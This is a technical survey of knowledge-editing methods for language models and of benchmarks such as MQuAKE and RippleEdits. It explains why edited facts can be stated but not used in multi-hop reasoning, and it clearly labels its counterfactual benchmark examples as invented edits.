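A fact in a model may be wrong or out of date, and retraining the whole model to correct it takes a lot of computation. A knowledge edit changes that one fact instead, either in the model's weights or in a separate memory. An edit is usually written (s, r, o → o\*), where o\* replaces o as the object for the subject s and the relation r. An example is (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak).

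Editing a fact in a model also tests whether the model combines facts. If an edit changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has to change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty, although the edit does not mention a marriage. A model that had only memorised "Carrie Johnson" would answer correctly before the edit but incorrectly after it. A counterfactual passage provides a similar test, but the model can read the changed fact in the text.

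### How MQuAKE builds an edited chain

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a benchmark. One item asks which city is home to the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator. It comes with two edits: (WALL-E, creator, Andrew Stanton → James Watt) and (University of Glasgow, headquarters location, Glasgow → Beijing).

| Hop | Original chain | Edited chain |
|---|---|---|
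| Who created WALL-E? | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| Who employed that person? | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| Where is the employer's headquarters? | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

The middle hop is not edited, but its answer changes because the bridge entity has changed. The model has to supply the fact that Watt worked at the University of Glasgow, which the original question did not require.

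Zhong, Wu and colleagues sampled chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, using 37 common relations and the 20% of entities with the most links in Wikipedia. They discarded every chain containing a fact that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could not recall. ChatGPT then phrased the question for each remaining chain in three ways.

Each counterfactual edit replaced the object of a fact with a random one that fits the same relation. An edit was kept only if the new chain still led to an answer, that answer differed from the old one, and GPT-J could recall the unedited facts in the new chain. This produced 9,218 items with one to four edits each.

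A second set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 items based on real changes between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata. Most differences were only changes in how the database classifies things, so the researchers kept six relations, including head of government, where the facts themselves had usually changed.

Most experiments use a sample of 3,000 counterfactual items. Zhong, Wu and colleagues replaced this sample in September 2024 because some of its edits conflicted with one another. Their results below come from the corrected paper and differ from those in the first version.

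### What counts as a success

The benchmark has three measures:

- **Edit-wise success** is the share of edits for which the model gives o\* when asked for that fact directly.
- **Instance-wise accuracy** is the share of items for which the model correctly gives every fact in the chain, one at a time.
- **Multi-hop accuracy** is the share of items for which the model correctly answers the whole question.

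Multi-hop accuracy is lenient because a model gets credit for an item if it answers any one of the three phrasings correctly. A model that got each phrasing right 5% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 14%.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues tested four ways of changing the weights. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the edited fact, and they restricted it to a single layer and limited how far the weights could move. MEND uses a separately trained network to convert the raw fine-tuning update into a better one. ROME finds the layer that holds the fact and rewrites the MLP there. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers to insert many facts at once.

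### Recalling the edit without using it

The table gives GPT-J's scores in percent when the researchers applied the edits for one item at a time.

| Method | Edit-wise | Instance-wise | Multi-hop | Multi-hop, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
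| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

MEMIT inserted 96.2% of the edits, and the edited model could state every fact in 91.3% of the chains. If it had joined those facts as often as the unedited model did, it would have answered about 37% of the questions, but it answered only 7.0%. Chain of thought helped ROME most, but ROME still reached only about half the unedited score. Vicuna-7B, a model based on Meta's LLaMA, showed the same pattern, falling from 30.2% to 4.9% after MEMIT's edits.

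The unedited 40.5% is not a clean measure of joining facts, however. Broken down by the number of hops, the scores with chain of thought are:

| Method | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 39.5 | 31.1 | 52.4 |
| MEND | 11.3 | 13.4 | 9.6 |
| ROME | 37.3 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| MEMIT | 23.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

The unedited model did best on the longest chains, whereas compounding errors would make it do worst on them. The paper's sample four-hop questions ask for a continent (Asia), an official language (English) and a capital (Washington, D.C.). A model can often guess such answers without following the chain. Once an edit changes the answer, the obvious guess is wrong, so part of the fall in accuracy after editing probably comes from losing lucky guesses, not from damage done by the edit.

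On two-hop questions, a model edited with ROME nearly matched the unedited model when it could write out its steps. It did far worse on the real-world changes in MQuAKE-T, although most of those questions also have two hops. ROME inserted every edit, but accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell from 34.3% before editing to 0.3%, and from 46.8% to 11.3% with chain of thought. MEND did much better, scoring 38.2% with chain of thought. Zhong, Wu and colleagues suggest that MEND may be especially good at editing relations such as head of state.

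Scores fell as more edits were made at once. With the edits for all 3,000 counterfactual items in place, MEMIT's score with chain of thought dropped from 11.8% to 5.4%.

### Faults in the benchmark

A separate team (Shaochen Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) audited the benchmark in *MQuAKE-Remastered* and found five kinds of fault. The counts are for the original sample of 3,000 items.

| Fault | Example | Items affected |
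|---|---|---|
| An edit for one item changes the answer to an item that should stay the same | One item makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while another still expects his country to be in Asia | 2,013, with 100 items edited |
| An edit for one item breaks the chain of another edited item | One item makes Black Speech the official language of Helsinki, while another needs it to be Finnish | 998, with all items edited |
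| Two edits contradict each other | The Ford Mustang's maker becomes both Nintendo and Fiat | 3 |
| All three phrasings leave out part of the chain | The question asks for Albert Mohler's religion instead of his employer's | 672 |
| The same item appears twice | – | 4 |

The paper reports that up to 33% or 76% of the items are corrupted, depending on the kind of clash between items. The 33% is the 998 edited items that clash when all 3,000 are edited. The 76% is the share of MQuAKE-T's items whose answers should stay the same but change when 100 others are edited. The paper calls both clashes "contamination", but neither involves training data.

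Neither clash affects the GPT-J table above, because Zhong, Wu and colleagues applied one item's edits at a time there and asked only about that item. The incomplete questions do affect it, and 633 of them remain in the corrected sample. Even if MEMIT's model had answered all 633 wrong, its score on the remaining questions would be only 8.9%, so the faults cannot explain the collapse.

These faults matter much more for tests with many edits and for methods that work well. Shaochen Zhong and colleagues developed one such method, GWalk, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and looks up edits in a database. With all 3,000 items edited, GWalk scored 39.6% on the original sample using Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the clashes between edited items raised the score to 71.4%, and repairing the other faults as well raised it to 71.5%.

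The repairs changed the gap between the two methods that the paper compares directly, but not their order. With 1,000 items edited and Vicuna-7B as the model, GWalk rose from 36.1% to 57.4%, while MeLLo, an earlier method that also stores edits outside the model, rose only from 14.4% to 14.6%. On MQuAKE-T, GWalk's lead narrowed from about 16 points to 11. A faulty answer key would probably hurt the stronger method more, since a method loses points to it only on questions it would otherwise have got right.

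The team handled the clashes with a program that hides any conflicting edits before each question. Edits already in the weights can't be hidden, so the team also selected 6,334 items whose edits are all compatible. On these, ROME scored below 1% on three models and MEND between 7% and 13%, while GWalk scored between 54% and 74%. With 100 items edited, nearly all of the questions were about facts that should not have changed, so ROME's score there shows that its accumulated edits had damaged the model generally, not only that it failed to use the new facts.

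### When the edit gives away the answer

The WALL-E item has another weakness. One of its edits states that the University of Glasgow has its headquarters in Beijing, and Beijing is the answer. A model could answer correctly by noticing that the question asks about a headquarters, without working out who created WALL-E.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, found that an edited object is exactly the final answer in 1,852 of the 3,000 items (62%). RAE, a method that retrieves relevant edits and gives them to the model, answered 95.0% of these items correctly but 78.8% of the full set, which implies about 53% on the rest. Some of that gap reflects real difficulty, because when the last fact in a chain is unedited, the model has to recall it, which is harder than reading it in an edit.

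Wu, Ding and colleagues added irrelevant edits to test whether methods relied on the leaked answers, and scores fell. With the most irrelevant edits added, RAE lost 9.8 points on the items with leaked answers and 10.9 points on the full set, so the drop is little evidence that RAE relied on leakage.

Reason-KE, the method proposed by Wu, Ding and colleagues, trains a model to judge which edits are relevant before it reasons. It averaged 90.2% and lost less than a point on the leaking items. They trained it on data made from the 9,218 counterfactual items, which they state do not overlap with the 3,000 test items. But Zhong, Wu and colleagues drew the 3,000 from the 9,218, so unless Wu, Ding and colleagues removed the test items first, the result is contaminated by test items in the training data.

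Leakage makes the low scores of methods that change the weights more striking. A model that just repeated the most recently inserted fact would be right on most items, yet the model edited with MEMIT answered only 7% of items correctly.

### Newer editors on the same questions

Recent methods do better when they prepare the model to use a fact as well as state it. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on GPT-J with MQuAKE's corrected sample. The figures are percentages.

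| Method | What it changes | Edited fact alone | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | small matrices added throughout the model | 47.6 | 9.8 |
| ROME | one MLP | 52.5 | 23.2 |
| CaKE | weights, by training on multi-hop examples made from the edit | 85.3 | 56.3 |
| MCircKE | only the parts of the network that contribute to a multi-hop answer | 85.2 | 59.3 |

ROME's multi-hop score in this table is three times the score Zhong, Wu and colleagues report without chain of thought, but its recall of edits is much lower, so the two papers evidently tested it differently. Within the table, CaKE and MCircKE produce the large gains. CaKE trains the model to use the new fact, which fits the earlier finding that small networks could use a fact as the second hop only if they had been trained to do so.

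MCircKE's result needs qualifying because the method uses information about the test question that nobody would have when updating a model in practice. To find which parts of the network to change, Zhao and colleagues join the facts of the test item's original chain into a multi-hop prompt.

AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that tries to insert facts without disturbing others, did no better than earlier methods on multi-hop questions. GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalled 48.7% of the facts edited with AlphaEdit and answered 9.5% of multi-hop questions correctly.

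Some papers use the benchmark's name for a score that is much easier to achieve. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) counts a success whenever the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. If the new answer were Beijing and the old one Emeryville, a model that gave Beijing 2%, Emeryville 1% and Glasgow 60% would pass, although it would answer "Glasgow". Such scores are not comparable with multi-hop accuracy.

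### RippleEdits: what should change and what should not

MQuAKE tests only whether a chain leads to its new answer. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) also examines what else an edit affects. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits and six criteria. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains several of the criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, and the table extends that example to all six.

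| Criterion | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Compositionality I | Give the new sibling's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling |
| Compositionality II | Name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Subject aliasing | Name the new sibling when asked about Prince Roger Nelson |
| Logical generalisation | Name Prince when asked for a sibling of the new sibling |
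| Relation specificity | Still name the same mother for Prince |
| Preservation | Still name Prince's other siblings |

The two compositionality criteria separate cases that MQuAKE averages together. The edited fact is the first hop in Compositionality I and the second hop in Compositionality II.

Cohen and colleagues found that the leading editing methods of the time did not make consistent changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored best. They acknowledge that the benchmark covers at most two hops and tests one edit at a time.

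*SUIT* (2025) introduces an editor of the same name. The paper's results, given as percentages for 100 edits to facts about well-known entities, show how far the criteria can diverge.

| Editor | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Subject aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 25.6 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| SUIT | 49.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The answer to a Compositionality II question is always the edited object. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave that object every time the question used another name for the subject, but never when it had to identify the subject through another fact. Shaochen Zhong and colleagues got a less extreme result with Llama 2 7B edited with ROME, which scored 37.4% on Compositionality I and 16.2% on Compositionality II for well-known entities. On edits based on recent changes, it scored about 50% on both, so the weakness on second hops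 does not always appear.

RippleEdits scores a method only on the edits it first succeeded in inserting, so the scores also rest on fewer than the full 100 edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that this left between 18 and 99 edits per condition in its own run, and warns against comparing methods on such different subsets. The edit itself also contains the answer to some of the benchmark's questions. *PropMEND* (2025) found the answer word for word in the edit for 31.9% of the questions in its test set about an edit's consequences.

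*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) compares more editors, testing ten, including its own, JNO, on 839 edits. These are some of the percentages for Llama 3 8B. The reasoning score covers questions that combine the edited fact with another.

| Editor | Edit recalled | Reasoning | Relation specificity |
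|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 37.3 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 43.2 | 55.7 |
| SAKE | 99.1 | 49.3 | 58.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 58.2 | 72.4 |

With each of the ten editing methods, the models recalled more than 94% of the edits, but the best reasoning score was 58.2%. That score probably overstates how well the models reasoned, because Huang and colleagues generated some consequences of each edit in advance and had every method insert those as well, so the models did not have to work out everything from the original edit.

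The relation specificity column shows that edits also damaged facts they should have left alone. After ROME's edits, the model correctly answered only about a third of questions about the subject's other facts. In a separate analysis of five editors on GPT-J, Huang and colleagues found that, on average, edits carried over to 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed but also spoiled 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same.

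### COMPKE: facts with more than one answer

In MQuAKE, each hop has one answer, and an edit swaps it for another. Real facts often have several answers, such as the actors in a film, and an update may add or remove one. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,924 questions built from such facts. Each edit has the form (s, r, O → O′), which replaces the set of answers O for subject s and relation r with the set O′. Many of the questions require the model to intersect two sets or check a condition.

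One question asks where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed. Before the edit, the filming locations are {Los Angeles} for *Christine* and {San Francisco, Los Angeles} for *Pacific Heights*, so the answer is Los Angeles. The edit changes the locations for *Christine* to {San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York}, so the answer becomes San Francisco and Los Angeles. The answer excludes New York because *Pacific Heights* was not filmed there.

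Cheng and colleagues score the answers that the edit should add (augment accuracy) and those that should remain (retain accuracy), then average the two. The table gives this average, in percent, for two methods that change the model's weights and two that store the edits outside them.

| Model | Edited items | ROME | MEMIT | MeLLo | PokeMQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 24.0 | 28.6 | 15.6 | 13.5 |
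| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,000 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 16.1 | 19.1 | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,000 | 0.6 | 17.1 | 11.6 | 10.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | – | – | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | – | – | 23.6 | 39.5 |

Researchers cannot change the weights of the two OpenAI models, which explains the gaps. The smaller models score low partly because they have trouble following instructions, and MeLLo and PokeMQA require the model to break down a question in a set format.

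The average can also hide a failed edit. A model that ignored the *Christine* edit and still answered "Los Angeles" would score 0% for the new city and 100% for the old one, averaging 50%. This seems to have happened with MEMIT on Llama 3.1 8B. With one item edited, it scored 4.9% on answers the edit should add and 33.2% on those it should keep, so most of its 19.1% average came from answers that were already correct before the edit.

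On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the weight-changing methods had the opposite problem. MEMIT scored 22.4% to MeLLo's 3.8%, but Cheng and colleagues read the responses and found that the edited model tended to repeat the new fact in reply to any related question, so it got credit for the added answers whether or not it had worked through the question.

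## Why an edited fact can be stated but not used

A model that MEMIT has edited can state nearly every new fact in MQuAKE and still fail most of the questions that depend on them. Much depends on where the edited fact sits in the chain, which is also what separates RippleEdits' two compositionality criteria. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, give the example of an edit that moves the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. Two kinds of question follow from it:

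- **The edited fact comes last.** "What is the capital of the country where Barcelona is located?" The answer is Hartford, the very word that the edit taught the model to say.
- **The edited fact comes earlier.** "Who is the mayor of the capital of Spain?" Hartford is now only the bridge entity. The model has to go on to a fact about Hartford that the edit never mentioned.

### How an average hides the harder case

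Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, sorted MQuAKE's two-hop questions by whether the edited object was the final answer or the bridge to it. It was the final answer in 241 of the 300 test cases for Qwen2.5-7B. After plain fine-tuning, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 81% to 89% of such questions correctly, but only about 30% of those where the edited object was the bridge.

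Fine-tuning's score for Qwen2.5-7B on all 300 cases was 71%, which matches the weighted average of 81% on 241 questions and 30% on the other 59. The 71% alone would suggest that the method mostly works. To measure the harder case properly, Shi collected a separate set of 213 questions, called bridge questions below, in which the edited object is only the bridge.

Methods that rewrite particular layers have the opposite weakness. The table gives percentage accuracy on two-hop questions. The ROME figures are from *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Those for PMET, a later method of the same family, are from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest are from Shi. The tests differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

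| Method | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes last |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, at layer 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 |
| PMET | 64.3 | 2.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 58 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 81–89 |

"Failed propagation" therefore covers at least two problems. ROME and related methods fail when the question doesn't name the subject of the edited fact. Fine-tuning fails when the model has to use the new object instead of just stating it.

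### Why a rewritten layer misses the second hop

Zhang and colleagues traced the first problem in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. When a question names Spain, the model looks up the capital in its early layers, at the word "Spain", but when it has to work out Spain from "the country where Barcelona is located", it does so in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. With the logit lens, the bridge's trace at the last word peaked at layers 15 to 17 and the answer's at layers 21 to 24, the same order as in earlier studies.

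The knowledge-editing methods ROME and PMET write a new fact into a model's early layers but leave the old fact in the later ones. Suppose an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to another city. The model can give the new capital when asked for it directly. But when asked for the capital of the country Barcelona is in, it must first identify the country as Spain, and it then retrieves the capital only from the later layers, which still hold Madrid.

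He et al. tested the effect of depth by using ROME to insert the same facts into GPT-J at layer 5, 10, 15 or 20. They then asked two-hop questions from MQuAKE with a prompt that encouraged an immediate answer. The edited fact was the first hop in 240 questions and the second hop in 359.

| Layers edited | Edited fact recalled when reworded | Two-hop, edited fact first | Two-hop, edited fact second | Average of the two |
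|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 14.6 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 |

(The recall column is for the first group of questions.)

They identify three faults. One is timing, which Biran and colleagues also found to be a problem in unedited models. A first-hop fact stored in layer 20 comes too late for the second hop to use it, but a second-hop fact has to be stored after the layer where the model finds the bridge entity. The same fact can be the first hop in one question and the second in another, so no single layer suits both.

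Another fault is that an edit in a late layer often fails to respond to a reworded question. ROME treats an MLP as a memory that turns a key, the layer's internal signal for the subject, into a value that leads to the object. It changes the MLP's output matrix *W* so that the subject's key *k*\* produces the new value *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the edited matrix *W*′ gives

*W*′*k* = *Wk* + *a*(*k*) × (*v*\* − *Wk*\*), where *a*(*k*) = (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

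and *C* records how keys usually vary. For the original wording *k* equals *k*\*, so *a* is 1 and the edit takes full effect. A rewording produces a somewhat different key, which usually makes *a* smaller. He and colleagues compared the subject's keys under two wordings and found that their cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. This accounts for part of the collapse at layer 20, but not all of it. Dividing two-hop accuracy by recall of the reworded fact gives 31% at layer 5 and only 10% at layer 20, so timing matters as well.

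The last fault is that the model may give the edited answer in place of the final one. Asked for the mayor of Spain's capital, the edited model may say "Hartford". He and colleagues counted the correct answers to questions whose first hop they had edited, then counted again after removing the bridge entity from the model's output. The unedited model's correct answers rose only from 121 to 125. After an edit at layer 5, they rose from 85 to 121, so the bridge entity had blocked about 30% of the answers the model could otherwise give. ROME also doesn't erase the old fact, since in 46% of cases the old answer was still among the model's ten most probable words. He and colleagues suggest that the edit drowns out the old fact with a stronger signal, which then drowns out the next hop too.

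### Several copies of one fact

Their remedy, Redundant Editing, inserts the same fact into several layers, so that at least one copy is likely to be in a useful layer. With six copies, average two-hop accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 16.1% for the best single layer. All of the gain came from questions where the edited fact was the second hop, and accuracy fell by five points when it was the first.

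Copying the edit has severe side effects. On CounterFact, a set of false facts for testing editors, He and colleagues found that the model kept the old object for neighbouring subjects, which the edit should not touch, in 76.3% of cases after one edit at layer 5 but in only 17.0% after six copies. Its text also became much more repetitive.

This damage may have inflated the gain. If an edit places the Burj Khalifa in Spain and the model then places most buildings in Spain, it will correctly answer "Spain" when asked which country has the world's tallest building, even if it didn't identify the building. After six copies, the model could name the unedited first hop of these questions only 50.1% of the time, down from 74.9%.

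Zhang and colleagues' more selective method, IFMET, makes the usual edit in the early layers and a second one in later layers, using a two-hop prompt such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On MQuAKE questions without chain of thought, IFMET raised accuracy from 6.5% to 33.4% where the edited fact came at the end of the chain, and from 12.1% to 20.2% where it came at the start. A smaller test showed that both the layer and the prompt of the second edit mattered. PMET alone scored 15.9%. Adding a second edit with a single-hop prompt in the later layers brought this to 17.7%, a two-hop prompt in the early layers to 15.1%, and a two-hop prompt in the later layers to 28.4%. The two-hop prompts came from MQuAKE's own triples, so some may have resembled the test questions.

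### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Fine-tuning fails differently. Shi trained Qwen2.5-7B on the false fact that gelato comes from Portugal, then asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated. The model answered "Rome", which follows from the old bridge entity, Italy. After a similar edit that moved the band The Fireballs to England, the model answered a question about the head of state of the band's country with "England", stopping at the new bridge entity.

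The models usually know both hops separately. After editing, the three models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts, and before editing they already knew 86% to 91% of the second hops. Shi therefore looked at the hidden state at the bridge position, which is the last word of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "originated" in "the country where gelato originated".

The first experiment located the layers where the second hop uses the bridge. Shi recorded the model's hidden state for an entity while it processed a neutral sentence such as "This is about Portugal", then inserted that state at the bridge position in one layer. In unedited models this helped in the early and middle layers and failed in the late ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, blocking attention to the bridge from layer 24 onwards left nearly all the correct answers intact, which shows that the model has mostly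 finished using the bridge by then.

Shi then did the same in models that had already learned the new fact. On a fill-in-the-blank form of the 213 bridge questions, the trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored between 21% and 28%. Replacing only the hidden state at the bridge with the state for the new entity raised their scores to 54% or 55%. The unedited model scores 51% on the same form with its original facts. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the gain didn't come from simply disturbing the network.

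Shi also measured the squared distance between the bridge's state and the new entity's state, relative to the size of the latter. At layer 24 this distance was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after fine-tuning. The model had learned to output "Portugal", but its internal state at "the country where gelato originated" was no nearer to the state for Portugal than before, and at this layer it was slightly further away.

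### Writing a fact as the model reads it

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training loss that moves the bridge to the right place:

*L*read = ‖*h*ₜ(*d*(*s*)) − *e*ₜ(*o*)‖² / ‖*e*ₜ(*o*)‖²

Here *d*(*s*) is a description of the bridge, such as "the country of origin of gelato", and *h*ₜ is the edited model's hidden state in layer *t* at the last word of that description. The target *e*ₜ(*o*) is the original model's hidden state in the same layer at the new object *o* in "This is about *o*". The second hop finishes using the bridge in layer *t*, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B.

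Pulling gelato towards Portugal could drag pizza along with it. A second term, *L*keep, has the same form but covers three other subjects of the same relation, and penalises any movement from where the original model had them. The full loss is

*L* = *L*LM + *w* × (*L*read + *L*keep)

where *L*LM is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the new fact and its paraphrases, and *w* is 3. The edited model generates the descriptions itself, and the training includes no multi-hop questions.

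The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent. An answer normally counts as correct if it contains the right name. Under the strict score, it must also not name the bridge or the old answer. The last column is the share of facts with the same relation but a different subject that the model still gets right.

| Method | Bridge questions | Bridge questions, strict | All 300 two-hop cases | Neighbouring facts kept |
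|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 15 | 71 | 42 |
| CaKE | 27 | 14 | 75 | 39 |
| Self-distillation | 34 | 20 | 70 | 43 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | – | 19 | 98 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| Unedited model, original facts | 54 | 35 | – | – |

LEGIBLE scores more than twice as high as fine-tuning on the bridge questions. It also scores higher than the unedited model does with its original facts, but this comparison is looser because the original and edited chains pass through different bridge entities and end in different facts. Some of the 17-point difference may come from easier second hops.

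A further experiment supports this result. Shi restored the true facts and used LEGIBLE to write them into the model again, which added no information. On two-hop questions whose second hops were not in the training, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. Fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. The model's own facts also seem to be partly stored in a form that makes them easier to state than to use.

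LEGIBLE also helped on Balesni and colleagues' test, which links invented people to real entities. Qwen2.5-7B answered 11% of the two-hop questions correctly after fine-tuning and 41% with LEGIBLE, compared with 66% when the question named the real entity. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 38% on bridge questions after fine-tuning and 78% with LEGIBLE.

The method still corrupts about a third of the neighbouring facts in Qwen2.5-7B, far more than AlphaEdit does. Most of the tests also edit one fact at a time and use two-hop chains.

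### Do models need practice at reasoning?

A rival explanation is that an edited model has not learned to reason with the new fact, so it needs training data that involve reasoning. *CaKE* (2025) takes this view. For each edit, a separate language model writes practice questions that require the edited model to combine the new fact with others. The paper reports gains wherever the edited fact sits in the chain, even though the training used only two-hop questions. In one example, an edit makes the baseball player Eddie Mathews a British citizen, so the capital of his country should be London. In this case, the logit lens showed a stronger trace of the bridge entity after CaKE's training than after AlphaEdit or MEMIT.

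Self-distillation uses the same idea without the outside model. The model being edited writes its own multi-hop questions about the new object, answers them with the new fact in its prompt, and trains on the answers.

In Shi's tests, CaKE and plain fine-tuning were indistinguishable on the bridge questions. CaKE scored 27% and fine-tuning 30% on Qwen2.5-7B, 34% and 30% on Llama 3 8B, and 31% and 30% on Qwen3-8B. Self-distillation scored a few points higher. CaKE's advantage in the average over all two-hop cases came from questions whose answers were already in its training text. Such questions may also explain CaKE's large lead over ROME in the study by Zhao and colleagues, which reports a single multi-hop score.

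The stronger bridge trace in *CaKE* need not contradict this, because the logit lens shows only which words a hidden state would lead the model to output, and on Shi's account that is the wrong property. To test this, Shi kept LEGIBLE's loss and changed only the target. Across the three models, pulling the bridge towards the vector that makes the model output the new object's name gave 22% to 23% accuracy on the bridge questions, which is worse than fine-tuning. Pulling it towards the model's reading of an unrelated entity gave 15% to 23%, while the reading of the right entity gave 62% to 71%. Across 18 training methods and settings on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy also correlated at 0.95 with how often the bridge's state was nearer to the new entity than to the old one.

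This is good evidence that practice questions don't fix small models' failures on bridge questions, although it comes from the designer of a competing method. Reasoning data can still be useful. Adding CaKE's questions to LEGIBLE raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 83% to 87%, though its score on bridge questions fell to 64%.

Nor does it show that the second hop is always intact. Shi's bridge questions end in facts the model knew before the edit. In the small network described earlier, practice in combining facts did help with the second hop. A faulty bridge may therefore explain failures when the first hop is new, and a lack of practice may explain failures when the second hop is new.

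### Keeping the edits outside the model

Another way to avoid the problem is to leave the weights alone and write the bridge entity out in words. Zhong and colleagues proposed such a method, MeLLo, together with MQuAKE. It stores every edit as a sentence in a list, and a search program finds the sentence closest in meaning to a given query. The model then works through a question in a loop:

1. It writes the next sub-question.
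2. It answers that sub-question from its own knowledge.
3. The search program retrieves the stored edit closest to the sub-question.
4. The model judges whether the edit contradicts its answer. If so, it adopts the edit. If not, it keeps its answer.
5. It writes the next sub-question using the result, or gives the final answer.

Their example asks for the capital of the country of which Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen.

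| Sub-question | Model's own answer | Retrieved edit | Conflict? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron | no | Jared Kushner |
| What is Kushner's country of citizenship? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada | yes | Canada |
| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital of the United States is Seattle | no | Ottawa |

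The search always returns something, even when no edit is relevant, so the check in step 4 has to reject most of the results.

GPT-3.5 answered 52.1% of items correctly when the list contained the edits for one MQuAKE item, and 30.9% when it contained the edits for all 3,000. GPT-J fell from 38.9% to 14.2%, still well above the 5.4% it scored after MEMIT inserted all the edits.

Retrieval explains part of the decline. The search found every needed edit for 88.1% of items with the short list and 59.7% with the full one. Zhong and colleagues also report that the model correctly answered 73.1% of the items for which the search found every edit, but with the full list that would be 43.6% of all items, more than the total score of 30.9%. The 73.1% may be left over from an earlier version of the dataset. By the other figures, the model answered at most 59% of the fully retrieved items with the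 short list and 52% with the full one, so much of the failure must lie in the other steps.

### How the loop breaks

One fault is that a sub-question may not match the edit it needs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this edit skipping in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*. A sub-question can be too coarse. If the stored edit concerns who is president of the United States and the model asks "Who is the First Lady of the United States?", it skips the step of identifying the president and answers from its old knowledge. A sub-question can also be too fine. If the stored edit places Los Angeles in Asia and the model asks which *state* the city is in, it does not use the edit.

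The IRAKE method searches for relevant edits before it splits the question. It shows the model the question that a promising edit answers, but not the new answer, which might confuse it. With Llama 3 8B and all edits stored, accuracy on 2,002 compatible MQuAKE items was 14.3% for MeLLo, 36.8% for a later method called PokeMQA, and 55.2% for IRAKE. The model's steps exactly matched the gold chain on only 7.3%, 25.0% and 44.8% of items, respectively, so even with IRAKE the model often reached a correct answer through different steps.

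The check for conflicts can also go wrong. Guo, Sun and colleagues give an example in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*. The model names Mozart as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the search returns an edit about the author of *The Little Prince*, Saint-Exupéry. The model wrongly treats this as a contradiction, replaces Mozart with Saint-Exupéry and asks about Saint-Exupéry's country, so every later step is sound but about the wrong person.

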